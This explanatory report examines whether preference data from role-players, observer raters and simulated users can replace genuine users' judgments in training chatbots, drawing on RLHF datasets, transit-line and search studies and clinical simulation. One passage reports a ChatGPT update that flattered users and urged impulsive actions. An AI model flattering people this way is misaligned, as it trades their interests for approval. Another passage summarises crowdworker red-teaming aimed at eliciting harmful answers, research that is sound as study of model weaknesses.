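# Validity of preference data collected from role-played rather than genuine users

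## What preference data are and who can stand in for the user

Preference data are records of which of two or more AI responses a person judged better. Developers use them to train language models and to compare finished ones. The person judging often did not need the answer. Companies and researchers hire people to write requests, act out a situation, or read other people's conversations and pick the better reply. Whether such feedback can replace feedback from people with a real need is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports using a measurement for a given purpose.

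Suppose someone writes to a chatbot late at night that their mother died three weeks ago and they cannot sleep. The system drafts two replies. Reply A acknowledges the death, mentions that poor sleep is common in early grief, and asks what the nights are like. Reply B offers a line of sympathy, then lists tips: a fixed bedtime, no screens, and less coffee. Which reply is better, and who should decide?

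### From a choice to a training signal

Developers call training on such choices reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In Lambert's (2025) textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the process starts with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. That model produces two or more responses to the same conversation, and a person picks one. The developers store the conversation with the chosen and rejected responses. They use many thousands of these records to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single number as its score. The first model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring responses more likely. No person has to read the responses at that stage, because the reward model scores them based on what it learned from the earlier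 choices.

Preference data can come from very few people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, using a team of 40 contractors and a reward model trained on rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. The contractors preferred the responses of a small InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. A separate group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, so the result did not depend on the tastes of a few individuals. But they too were judging responses to other people's requests. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values at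 large.

The usual reward model turns choices into scores by way of the Bradley–Terry rule, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose the reward model gives the listening reply a score of 2 and the list of sleep tips a score of 1. The rule then predicts that people will choose the listening reply about 73% of the time. The prediction is 50% when the scores are equal and about 95% when they differ by 3. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so 102 and 101 also give about 73%.

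In training, the developers know the choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable under the rule. The penalty for each record is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule assigned to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked the listening reply and 1.31 if they picked the tips, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more. The best-fitting gap between the two scores is about 1 if 73 people in 100 choose the listening reply and zero if 50 do. With a gap of zero, the scores give further training no basis for favoring either reply.

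The formula has no term for who made the choice or why, so 73 choices by bereaved people and 73 by contractors produce the same gap. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference too. Some early projects asked raters to mark which reply they preferred, and how strongly, on an eight-point scale, but, as Lambert notes, the developers still reduced the answer to a binary signal before training the reward model. A mourner who found the list of tips hurtful and a contractor who found it slightly worse than the other reply would leave identical records.

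### Five sources of feedback

What a person can know about a reply depends on whether they have the need that prompted the message and whether they took part in the conversation. Five sources of preference data differ in these two respects.

| Source | Has the need? | Took part in the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine user: uses the system because of a need of their own | Yes | Yes |
| Paid participant speaking for themselves | In part: the views are their own, the occasion is not | Yes |
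| Role-player: converses as if they had a need or intention that they do not have | No | Yes |
| Observer rater: judges a conversation from outside, often by imagining themselves as the user | No | No |
| Simulated user: a language model that writes the user's side | No | It writes the messages, but no person takes part |

The genuine user in the example is awake at three in the morning. They know much that the message leaves out, perhaps that the illness lasted a year or that giving up coffee last week didn't help. A list of sleep tips may seem useful or insulting to them, and they won't know which until they read it. But their feedback usually contains little information. Some applications ask ordinary users to choose the better of two replies, but many offer only a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses "love reactions", hearts that users can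 attach to a response, as its training signal and acknowledges that they are sparse. If the mourner left a heart, the developer would learn that they liked that reply but would have no second reply to compare it with.

Paid participants who speak for themselves give their real opinions, but in a conversation that someone else arranged. If researchers ask for a personal topic, a participant might bring up a parent who died some years ago. The grief is real, but the participant is talking to a chatbot because the researchers asked them to, rather than because grief is keeping them awake.

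A role-player follows an instruction, for instance to be a person who has recently lost their mother, and makes up the rest. Because they write the messages themselves, they notice when a reply ignores something they said. They cannot check whether the reply would have helped, because they do not need the help and can leave the situation behind when the task ends. An observer rater has even less to go on, with only the text of the conversation, a set of guidelines, and their own idea of what a bereaved stranger would want. However, they do have time and a clear head, which the mourner may lack. This report calls both role-players and observer raters "stand-ins" when their feedback replaces a genuine user's.

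A simulated user is a language model that writes plausible sentences about being tired or losing a mother, though no real person is tired or bereaved. Developers sometimes have a model grade the replies too. Simulated users are now used for training as well as testing. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains assistants through conversation with language models playing the user.

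Published work does not always distinguish among the five. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative and too uniform in style, seldom pushed back when the system made a mistake, and rated the service more favorably than the people did. On a 0-to-100 index of resemblance to human behavior and feedback, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call the 451 participants "real users", but they were crowd workers playing customers described in written instructions, in one case to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and had no trip of their own at stake. The study therefore measures the gap between simulated users and role-players.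 The gap between role-players and genuine customers remains unknown, so the study could underestimate how far simulated users differ from genuine ones.

The person who writes a prompt need not be the person who judges the responses. Most InstructGPT prompts came from customers who had typed them into OpenAI's trial interface, and contractors ranked the responses, so the requests were genuine but the ratings came from observers. For the very first models, contractors also wrote the prompts, some of them to match uses that applicants on a waiting list had described. One reason to split the two jobs deliberately is that people may reward flattery when they judge replies to their own prompts. Lambert lists as an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, whether the same person should do both. The practical objection to splitting them is that a long conversation has to continue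 in real time, and only the person typing is there to choose between replies.

### Validity as a property of a use

*The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by the American Educational Research Association and two other professional bodies, ties validity to the interpretation of scores for a particular use, and advises against speaking of "the validity of the test" without specifying that use. The same caution applies to preference data. Contractors' choices might be good evidence about which of two explanations of a spreadsheet formula is clearer but poor evidence about how to answer someone in mourning, even if both sets of choices are in the same file.

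Genuine users can also prefer responses that are not good for them. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train ChatGPT. After the resulting update, ChatGPT flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the new signal, because user feedback can favor agreeable responses. Users can also misjudge how useful a model is. In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), people who solved crosswords with the help of a language model clearly preferred one model to the others, yet it significantly improved accuracy on only one of five puzzles. Agreement with genuine users is therefore the right measure if the aim is a model whose replies users will prefer, but only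 part of the right measure if the aim is to benefit them.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adapts a method from educational testing to machine learning. To check whether scores are valid for a given use, researchers state the conclusion they want to draw from the scores, list every condition it depends on, and look for evidence on each. For acted feedback, the conclusion is that a model trained on stand-ins' choices will give the replies that people with the need would choose. That conclusion depends on three conditions, each of which can fail independently.

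The requests have to be representative of those genuine users make. A role-player whose instructions mention a bereavement will probably bring it up in the first line. A genuine user might ask about the dose of an over-the-counter sleeping pill and mention their mother's death four messages later, if at all. If no role-player writes that kind of conversation, the data will contain no preferences between responses to it.

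The responses being compared have to be ones a genuine user would get. A chatbot's second reply depends on what the person wrote after the first, so a small difference in how someone plays the user can lead to a different pair of replies. A model might also answer differently if something in the conversation marks it as an exercise. In either case, the rater could judge well between two replies that a genuine user would not see.

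Finally, a stand-in may not choose the same reply as the genuine user, even when given the same conversation and the same two replies. There is some reason to expect this of observers, at least. *Online vs Offline* (2024) compared ratings of empathetic chatbots by people who had talked to them with ratings by outsiders, and concluded that the outsiders' assessments did not effectively mirror the users' experience. The outsiders also agreed poorly among themselves.

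Meeting one condition does not make up for failing another. Using customers' prompts made the requests in InstructGPT's data much more representative, but it did not make contractors' rankings any more likely to match those the customers would have given.

### Reliability, and raters who agree and are wrong

Developers more often report reliability, which is how consistent a measurement is when it is repeated, either with the same rater on another day or with several raters on the same item. Preference data need some consistency but do not always have it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They compared 683 pairs of near-identical items, each pair rated by the same person, and in a fifth of them the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater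 gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

Random slips cancel out as more raters are added, but an error that all the raters share remains and is harder to spot. Suppose a company's guidelines define a helpful reply as one containing information the user can act on. Ninety out of a hundred contractors might then choose the list of sleep tips, and the company would report excellent agreement, even though most people in the mourner's position would have chosen the other reply. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point with the word "helpful": one rater may take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and a rater who always applies the first meaning will pass every test of consistency. Stand-ins have a particular reason to share errors, because none of them has the user's need.

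Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, compared users' ratings of their own conversations with ratings by outside observers. They recruited 51 university students and staff, who brought their own questions to what was presented as a search assistant, and 25 other participants, who played the assistant. The users graded each conversation from 0 to 4. Three observers then graded the same conversations, revised their grades twice, and met to discuss their remaining disagreements. Their agreement rose from −0.13 to 0.96 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The starting figure understates their agreement, since in more than 85% of cases all three grades matched or only one differed, by a single step. Chu and colleagues also took pairs of conversations that the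 same user had graded differently and checked whether the observers' merged grades ranked them the same way. They did so for 71% of pairs, both before any discussion and after it.

Some of the information observers lacked was not in the transcript. Among the 33 conversations with the widest gaps between user and observers, users had marked several down because the answers were too short or too long for their patience, and two because the assistant took too long to reply, a delay that observers reading a finished transcript do not experience. The questions were mostly everyday ones and the assistants were people, so the 71% figure should not be applied to a chatbot and a bereaved user. The reason the figure did not change probably does apply there, since discussion gives observers each other's opinions but no further information from the user.

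### The comparison with medicine

Medicine has used stand-ins for decades. A standardized patient is a person trained to portray a patient the same way each time, and medical schools employ them to teach and examine clinicians. An unannounced standardized patient visits a clinic without telling the clinician that the visit is a test. Researchers also ask people, called analogue patients, to watch a recorded consultation and imagine being the patient, which makes them observer raters. Medicine is a useful comparison because clinics have many actual patients, so researchers can compare the stand-ins' behavior and ratings with theirs.

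Standardized patients are an imperfect model for role-played users, mainly because the actors serve a different purpose. Most standardized patients are used to assess clinicians. Teachers decide in advance what a good consultation contains, and the actor gives every candidate the same chance to show it. A role-player who produces preference data also helps set the standard, because their choice between two replies becomes part of what the model learns to treat as a good reply. An actor can portray grief well enough to examine a doctor without wanting what a grieving person wants. Evidence that clinicians cannot tell actors from patients therefore bears on the requests and the responses, but by itself gives little reason to trust the actors' preferences.

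## Where role-play enters the main datasets

A message like the mourner's could enter a dataset in several ways. A worker might invent the death or recall one from their own life, or a real customer might write the message and a worker judge only the replies. The best-known datasets from 2018 to 2022 differ in this respect, and their creators published enough of the instructions to show how. Workers were not assigned a character to play in any of the first five datasets below. Most of the pretending was partial, and some workers did not pretend at all.

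### Genuine requests judged by contractors

The share of InstructGPT training prompts written by contractors varied widely by training stage, according to counts by Ouyang and colleagues. Contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts for the first stage, in which the model learned to imitate answers that contractors had also written. They thought up fewer tasks than that, because the researchers built several training examples from one instruction by varying the worked examples attached to it. The reward model's training prompts were mostly genuine, with 26,584 from customers and 6,623 from contractors. The final stage, reinforcement learning, used only customers' prompts.

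Customers' prompts did not always express a need. Ouyang and colleagues took prompts only from OpenAI's trial interface and excluded requests from customers' finished products. One of their illustrative prompts, modeled on real ones, is a request for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach and befriends a seal. Someone who typed a prompt like that may have wanted the story, or may have wanted to see what the model would do.

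InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairs. They were to infer what the user wanted and skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. The instructions for the final evaluations told them to decide borderline cases by asking themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant" helping with the task. Pretence entered the data here, because the contractors had to imagine being a user about whom they knew only the prompt.

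Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractor's reading could differ from what the user intended. Early in the project, they asked contractors to mark whether a response was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the response. Contractors judged the user's intent unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts. They found a request for advice in only 3.9%, so they would rarely have had to rank replies to someone like the mourner.

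### Help requested to order

Anthropic had the same crowdworkers write the messages and judge the responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a chat window in which crowdworkers typed a message, saw two responses, chose one and continued from there. For the helpfulness data, they could ask for advice or information, or set any task that a model can do in text, and they chose the more helpful and honest response.

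These instructions did not require workers to pretend, and a worker who had a letter to write could ask the model for help with it. But Anthropic also sent its regular workers a list of things to try, and most of the suggestions were exercises whose results the workers had no use for, such as pasting in an article and asking for a summary in exactly two bullet points, asking the model whether it has a family, or having it turn an email full of curse words into a friendly one.

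That matters more for some requests than for others. A worker can count the bullet points in a summary without needing the summary. The longer instructions also mention telling the model about "a difficult personal situation", where helping might mean showing empathy. A worker who had made up the situation would have struggled to tell whether a reply helped, as role-players usually do.

The amount of work suggests that crowdworkers invented many of their requests. At an early stage, about 20 workers accounted for roughly 80% of the data. If that share held for all 118,000 helpfulness comparisons, with about four comparisons per conversation, these workers averaged more than a thousand conversations each. Few people would bring a thousand needs of their own to a chatbot during one project. Anthropic also discouraged repetition, and Bai and colleagues suggest that experienced workers may have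 drifted toward more esoteric conversations as a result.

Quality checks focused on the workers' requests. Bai and colleagues spot-checked how well workers wrote because they guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well. They did not select workers for agreement with other people's choices. When they later compared about 320 examples, workers and Anthropic's researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. They also tried having workers review each other's conversations. Workers who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so the scores partly reflected the topic. This leaves little independent evidence that the workers judged well, though low agreement does not show that they judged badly.

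### Feigned attacks

For the harmlessness data, workers did feign their intentions. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, report on 324 US crowdworkers asked to "make the AI behave badly". Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Workers chose their own topics, wrote a short plan before each attack, and after every turn picked the more harmful of two responses. At the end they rated their success from 0 to 4. Bai and colleagues took their harmlessness comparisons from part of this collection, so the two papers' totals overlap.

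A worker who asked how to build a bomb was pretending to want one, but really did want the model to give in, since that was the job. The worker's choice between two responses is therefore good evidence of which one looked worse to someone trying to catch the model out, but weaker evidence of which would have been more useful to a bomb-maker. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether workers had the expertise to evaluate answers about explosives or methamphetamine. They also tried asking how actionable the responses were, but got no clear signal.

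Pay also affected the attacks. Most workers earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some saved time by reusing a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for one group after another. About 50 people carried out roughly 80% of the attacks.

Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 transcripts to see whether outsiders would call the same attacks successful. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32 on Fleiss' kappa. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also excluded the attacker. Attackers may have had goals that the transcripts did not show, or they may have graded their own work more generously.

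In training, the developers reversed the workers' choices so that the reward model gave the more harmful response the lower score. But each conversation had already continued from the more harmful response, so many exchanges in the collection deteriorate. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to let conversations continue from the better response.

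### Workers' own troubles

The workers behind two widely used collections of conversations about feelings were supposed to talk about their own lives, although such conversations seem the most likely place for acting. For EmpatheticDialogues, Rashkin, Smith and colleagues asked 810 US workers to choose an emotion word and describe a situation in which they had felt that way (*Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, 2018). Each then talked about the situation with another worker, who saw neither the word nor the description.

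To cover 32 emotions evenly, the researchers offered new workers the three emotions that others had chosen least, and steered returning workers to those they had themselves chosen least. Someone who couldn't readily remember feeling "faithful" could have made up a memory, and the transcript would not show it, although the instruction was to remember rather than act.

EmpatheticDialogues contains no preference comparisons. Models learned from it by imitating the listeners or by choosing replies the listeners had written. When Rashkin and colleagues tested the models, 221 US workers stood in for the people who had shared their memories. The workers read conversations from the dataset and rated the models' replies for empathy, relevance and fluency.

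ESConv, a collection of emotional support conversations, comes closer to recording people with a present need. For *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) paired crowdworkers who sought help with others they had trained to give it. Before each conversation, the help-seeker picked one of five problems, such as a breakup or a job crisis, described its cause, and said whether the experience was current or from earlier in life. It was current in 75.2% of conversations. Because the help-seekers reported having these problems themselves, it would be wrong to call ESConv role-played. However, they were doing paid work, and Liu and colleagues relied on their word.

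The help-seekers also rated how helpful the supporter had been after every two messages they received, and about 80% of these ratings were four or five stars out of five. The average intensity of their negative emotion, on a scale from 1 to 5, fell from 4.04 before the conversation to 2.14 after it. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the support worked, but a fall in intensity was also one of their criteria for accepting a conversation, and they kept only 1,053 of the 2,472 they had collected. The published collection therefore cannot show how often such conversations help. Its ratings also don't show what the help-seekers would have thought of a different reply, because they saw only one reply at each point.

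### Chosen topics and chosen use

Two later collections come closer still to ordinary use. One of them, PRISM, paid people to speak for themselves, and is the source of the inconsistent ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues examined. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants born in 75 countries and asked each for six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something that people around them disagree on. Participants wrote their own prompts, rated up to four models' answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they had rated highest. Kirk and colleagues gave them no guidelines on what makes an answer good because they wanted participants to apply their own standards.

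Nobody in PRISM had to pretend, and on a question such as abortion the researchers wanted the participant's own view. But the conversations were still artificial, because each participant had to hold six of them, of at least two turns each, whether or not they had six things to ask. The answers were also unusually short because the researchers instructed the models to use 50 words or fewer. PRISM is better evidence of which opinions and manners people like in a chatbot than of what they want from it when something has gone wrong.

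For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to let them collect and publish the conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, people used the service for their own purposes. They were not paid or assigned tasks, and they did not need an account. In a sample of the English conversations, 61.9% opened with a request for help with writing or for creative writing. The consent requirement has its own selection effect, because someone who is grieving, for example, may not want to talk about it in a conversation that could be published.

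Even a log of voluntary use can contain traffic that does not come from people with needs. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in the daily number of conversations and IP addresses toward the end of a later WildChat release, which runs to July 2025. Its analysis stops before September 2024 to avoid most of this traffic, which did not look like conversation. WildChat also lacks ratings, so it cannot show which of two replies a user would have chosen, although it can supply genuine requests for which others can judge replies. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the transcripts, they used GPT-4 to grade the model on a standard test.

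| Dataset | Who wrote the user's side | What they pretended | Who judged | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, reward-model training data | Customers (80% of prompts) and contractors (20%) | Customers: nothing asked of them. Contractors: invented tasks | Contractors, as observers | 33,207 prompts, 4–9 ranked responses each |
| Anthropic helpfulness | Crowdworkers | Nothing required, though many requests were probably exercises | The same crowdworkers | About 118,000 comparisons |
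| Anthropic red teaming | Crowdworkers | Harmful intent | The same crowdworkers, plus reviewers for 1,000 transcripts | 38,961 attacks |
| EmpatheticDialogues | Crowdworkers | Nothing: they recalled their own experiences | Nobody during collection | 24,850 conversations |
| ESConv | Crowdworkers | Nothing: they reported their own problems | The help-seekers, with star ratings | 1,053 conversations |
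| PRISM | Paid participants | Nothing: they gave their own views | The same participants | 8,011 conversations, 68,371 scored responses |
| WildChat | Voluntary users of a free chatbot | Nothing asked of them | Nobody | 1,039,785 conversations |

No dataset in the table has a genuine user with a pressing need comparing two replies. Replies to genuine requests are judged by someone other than the user or not at all, and people who judge replies to their own requests are doing so as part of a job. ESConv comes closest, but its help-seekers rated messages from people, one reply at a time.

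### Current practice

Some of these collections remain in use. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of models tuned to individual users, uses PRISM because few datasets have the features it needs. Researchers also combine sources with very different degrees of pretence. *An Offline Mobile Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (2025) uses ESConv, which it describes as 1,300 conversations, and about 3,700 conversations in which language models play both the person seeking help and those giving it. Unless the developers label the conversations, a model trained on both sources gets no indication of whether a breakup was reported by a worker or generated.

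Commercial developers have feedback from people using a finished product, which academic researchers mostly lack. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 shows that genuine users' approval is used in training, at least sometimes. OpenAI's account of the update does not show how much weight that approval carries relative to hired raters' choices.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reports that more than 170 mental health experts helped the company teach ChatGPT to recognize distress, calm a conversation and guide people toward care. The company says this work led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behavior. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* adds that experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses, and that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o.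 Compliance with OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% on prompts related to psychosis, and from 50% to 97% on emotional dependence.

Clinicians who review responses are observer raters, but their task differs from that of contractors asked which reply they would rather receive. Clinicians can judge a reply by what tends to help or harm patients, including patients who would have preferred a different reply. That is a good reason to ask clinicians rather than users if the aim is safe treatment of people in crisis, but it does not make their ratings a record of what users prefer. The compliance figures instead measure how closely the model follows OpenAI's own description of a good response.

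The conversations under review may not have been genuine either. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails* notes that OpenAI evaluates its models on high-risk test prompts as well as real-world data. OpenAI estimates that conversations of this kind involve between 0.07% and 0.15% of users in a given week, so a random sample of 10,000 users would contain only about 7 to 15 such users. Test prompts supply enough cases to measure improvement, but whether the improvement carries over to real conversations depends on how closely the prompts resemble what people in crisis write.

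These disclosures are not enough to estimate how much current training data is acted. Readers cannot tell from the number of experts how many comparisons they supplied, or from a compliance rate who wrote the prompts behind it. For InstructGPT, readers can work out that contractors invented a fifth of the reward model's training prompts, because Ouyang and colleagues listed the prompts by author for each stage of training. A similar list for a current model would also need to show who judged the responses, with separate entries for simulated users and for models acting as judges.

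Without such a list, it is hard to tell who the "users" in a company's report are. In a later post about recognizing risk in sensitive conversations, OpenAI reports that internal testing found "no meaningful user preference" in everyday chats between responses with and without a new safety feature. These users could be customers, employees or hired testers.

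## How acted requests, crises and attacks differ from genuine ones

Who writes a request matters only if people with a need write differently from people who imagine one. Some of the most direct evidence predates today's chatbots and comes from telephone services and search engines. These had many genuine users, and researchers also tested them on recruits with assigned tasks, so the two groups can be compared.

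### Callers with a bus to catch

From 2005, people who phoned Pittsburgh's transit authority when its operators were off duty reached an automated system called Let's Go, which asked for a starting point, a destination and a time, then suggested a bus. In *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007) compared 200 of these calls with 102 calls by recruits. They based the recruits' sessions on the usual arrangements in 15 earlier studies of spoken systems. The 39 recruits, all from the University of Pittsburgh, came to a lab, practiced for two minutes, and called from a landline about three assigned trips. The trips were shown on maps so that recruits would choose their own words.

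The recruits were more patient. They took more turns, used more words per turn, and spoke faster. Genuine callers interrupted more often, pressed more keys, and asked for more help. The system obtained enough information to give an answer in 80.7% of the recruits' calls but only 67% of the genuine calls. The recruits did better even though one of their three trips involved a change of buses, which the system was not designed to handle.

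Most genuine callers began with a route number because they already knew which bus they took and wanted to know when it would come. Recruits often began with a place because their instructions gave them a journey to plan. A developer relying only on the recruits' calls would therefore have focused on journey planning, although most genuine callers wanted arrival times. About 20% of the genuine callers' opening utterances contained only background noise, compared with 2% of the recruits'.

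Callers in both groups supplied information at similar rates, and the system asked for information and confirmed it about as often with each group. Ai and colleagues therefore suggest that recruits' calls may be adequate for training a simulated caller that only has to get the sequence of questions and answers right, but not for studying interruptions or keypad use.

Pretence cannot explain all of the difference in completion. The recruits came from one university and called from a quiet room on a good telephone line. Ai and colleagues mention that genuine callers may have been out on the street or worried about missing a bus. Acted requests usually lack such circumstances as well as a real need.

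If recruits made every system look better by the same amount, comparisons between systems would still be correct, and preference data consist of comparisons. Black, Burger and colleagues could check this in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* because several research teams had built rival systems for the same Pittsburgh bus information line. In the control test, speech researchers from the participating sites phoned each system with assigned trips. The three most stable systems then answered the public's calls for 14 days each. The researchers checked the calls by hand and counted how many ended with a correct answer.

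| System | Correct answer, assigned trips | Correct answer, public's calls |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% |
| System 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% |
| System 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% |

System 3 did much better than System 4 in the control test, where the calls were acted, but worse when the Pittsburgh public called. In each test, the gap between the two systems is about two and a half times its standard error, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. Choosing a system based on the acted calls would have given the public the one that worked less well for them.

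Much of the change came from speech recognition. System 3 misrecognized 28% of words in the control test and 43% in the live test, while System 4's error rate rose from 28% to 36%. Black and colleagues point out that System 4 asked for one piece of information at a time, which probably kept the public's answers short and predictable. The researchers who called in the control test may not have needed that guidance, because they were experts on such systems, though most knew little about Pittsburgh. The reversal could therefore be due more to who the callers were than to their acting. Developers who rely on experienced crowdworkers have the same problem, because those workers have learned from many conversations how to talk to a chatbot.

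The public's calls were also shorter on all three systems, for example 111 seconds instead of 155 on System 1. Some of these callers hung up before getting any information, and Black and colleagues counted those calls as failures. They note that in some cases the bus may have arrived, which would not cause a caller with an assigned trip to hang up because that caller isn't waiting for a bus.

### Searches people chose for themselves

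In the bus studies, the recruits and the public were different people in different places. Russell and Grimes, in *Assigned tasks are not the same as self-chosen Web search tasks*, largely avoided this problem by having the same people do both kinds of task. In 2005, Google recruited 401 people, balanced to resemble US internet users. They worked on their own computers, usually at home, and did not know that Google was running the study. Some tasks were assigned, such as finding the street address of the nearest branch of a grocery chain for someone who had just moved. For another task, participants chose something they were "genuinely interested in finding or learning about" and searched for it.

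Participants spent an average of 287 seconds on their own searches and 154 seconds on assigned ones. They typed fewer different queries in their own searches, 1.36 compared with 1.83, and never reworded a query in 78% of them, compared with 62% of assigned searches. They used the back button about three times per search in their own searches and one and a half times in assigned ones, because they kept returning to the same page of results to try another link.

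Russell and Grimes think people were more engaged when the search was their own. They also point to the instructions for the assigned searches, which gave people plenty of words to type and made it clear when the task was finished. People's own goals were looser, such as "find a leather jacket", and someone looking for a jacket may not know which one they want until they see it.

The tasks also differed in subject, which could explain part of the gap. Assigned tasks asked for a local business, a product or an image, whereas participants could search for anything in their self-chosen tasks. However, they spent longer on their own searches than on any of these three kinds of assigned task. Russell and Grimes excluded a fourth kind, news, because people went about it so differently. The study also asked participants to come up with an interest for the self-chosen searches, so the results do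 not show how either kind of task compares with a search nobody requested.

Recruits stayed on the phone longer than genuine callers, but searchers gave up on assigned tasks sooner than on their own. Correcting acted data by assuming that stand-ins always try too hard, or always too little, would therefore be a mistake. A difference in what makes people stop is a more likely explanation for both results. Recruits stop when they have carried out their instructions, while genuine callers stop when the bus comes or they lose patience, and people shopping for a jacket stop when they find one they like or run out of time.

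The same may apply to a conversation about grief. A role-player told to ask for help with sleep after a bereavement is finished once the chatbot has given some. Someone who is actually grieving might close the window after the first sentence of a list of tips, or still be writing an hour later about something else. Role-players could then supply too many preference comparisons from the orderly middle of a conversation and too few from the point where a genuine user would have left or changed the subject.

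### Patients who accept advice

Doctors who have met both actors and patients sometimes remark on how agreeable the actors are. Green, Hamm and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing evidence-based practice implementation*, interviewed 12 primary care physicians immediately after each had seen two standardized patients by video. The actors played people on long-term opioid treatment for pain who, for example, drank alcohol, missed appointments, or wanted a higher dose. The physicians had new guidelines for these situations and saw each actor three times. The actors' colleagues announced what had happened between visits.

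Many of the physicians found the performances realistic, and one was "shocked" by the realism. Others said their own patients would not have accepted the plan. One described the actors as "very calm, very reasonable, willing to listen", and thought they understood medical matters far better than many patients do. Another reported "much harder stops" with real patients, however good the relationship. The physicians who raised this had seen different scenarios, so a single badly written part does not explain their objections.

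Green and colleagues suggest the actors' training as an explanation. Standardized patients learn to recognize and reward a clinician's skill, which is useful when the clinician is a student, but it also leads them to agree with a physician who follows the guideline well. Role-players who write preference data may do something similar without any training if they have read a description of good responses and become cooperative when they see one. The resulting conversations would contain few examples of users who hear sound advice and refuse it, so the model would learn little about how to respond when that happens.

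The choice of scenarios also made the sample milder. The guidelines covered aggressive behavior, but the researchers left it out of the simulation after an advisory board of patients and clinicians raised concerns that the label was subjective and open to racial and gender bias. The decision was reasonable, but it removed some of the encounters in which patients are least agreeable. People who write role-play instructions for an AI company may have equally good reasons to avoid certain characters.

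The interviews are weak evidence on how large the difference is. Twelve physicians compared two actors with their memories of many patients, and difficult patients are easier to remember. Nobody measured how often either group refused advice. The physicians also knew they were talking to actors, which could have changed their own behavior and made the visits smoother.

### Conversations about self-harm

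Realism matters most in conversations about suicide or self-harm, where it is also hardest to achieve. Researchers cannot ethically put people into a crisis to see what they write, so they write the prompts for many safety tests themselves. Most of these prompts are one message long and quite explicit.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined test prompts and real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI. Ash is trained to notice risk and offer crisis resources, such as the number of the US Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. A separate classifier checks users' messages and displays a banner with similar resources when it detects suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The company trained the classifier on real usage rather than examples its developers had made up.

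The researchers randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model screened each conversation four times and flagged possible risk. Psychologists read the flagged conversations that the classifier had missed and decided whether the risk was real and whether Ash had offered help. In December the researchers raised the threshold for a flag because the September setting had produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep up with.

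| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Flagged conversations the classifier missed | 276 | 68 |
| Missed conversations in which psychologists confirmed risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed conversations with no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

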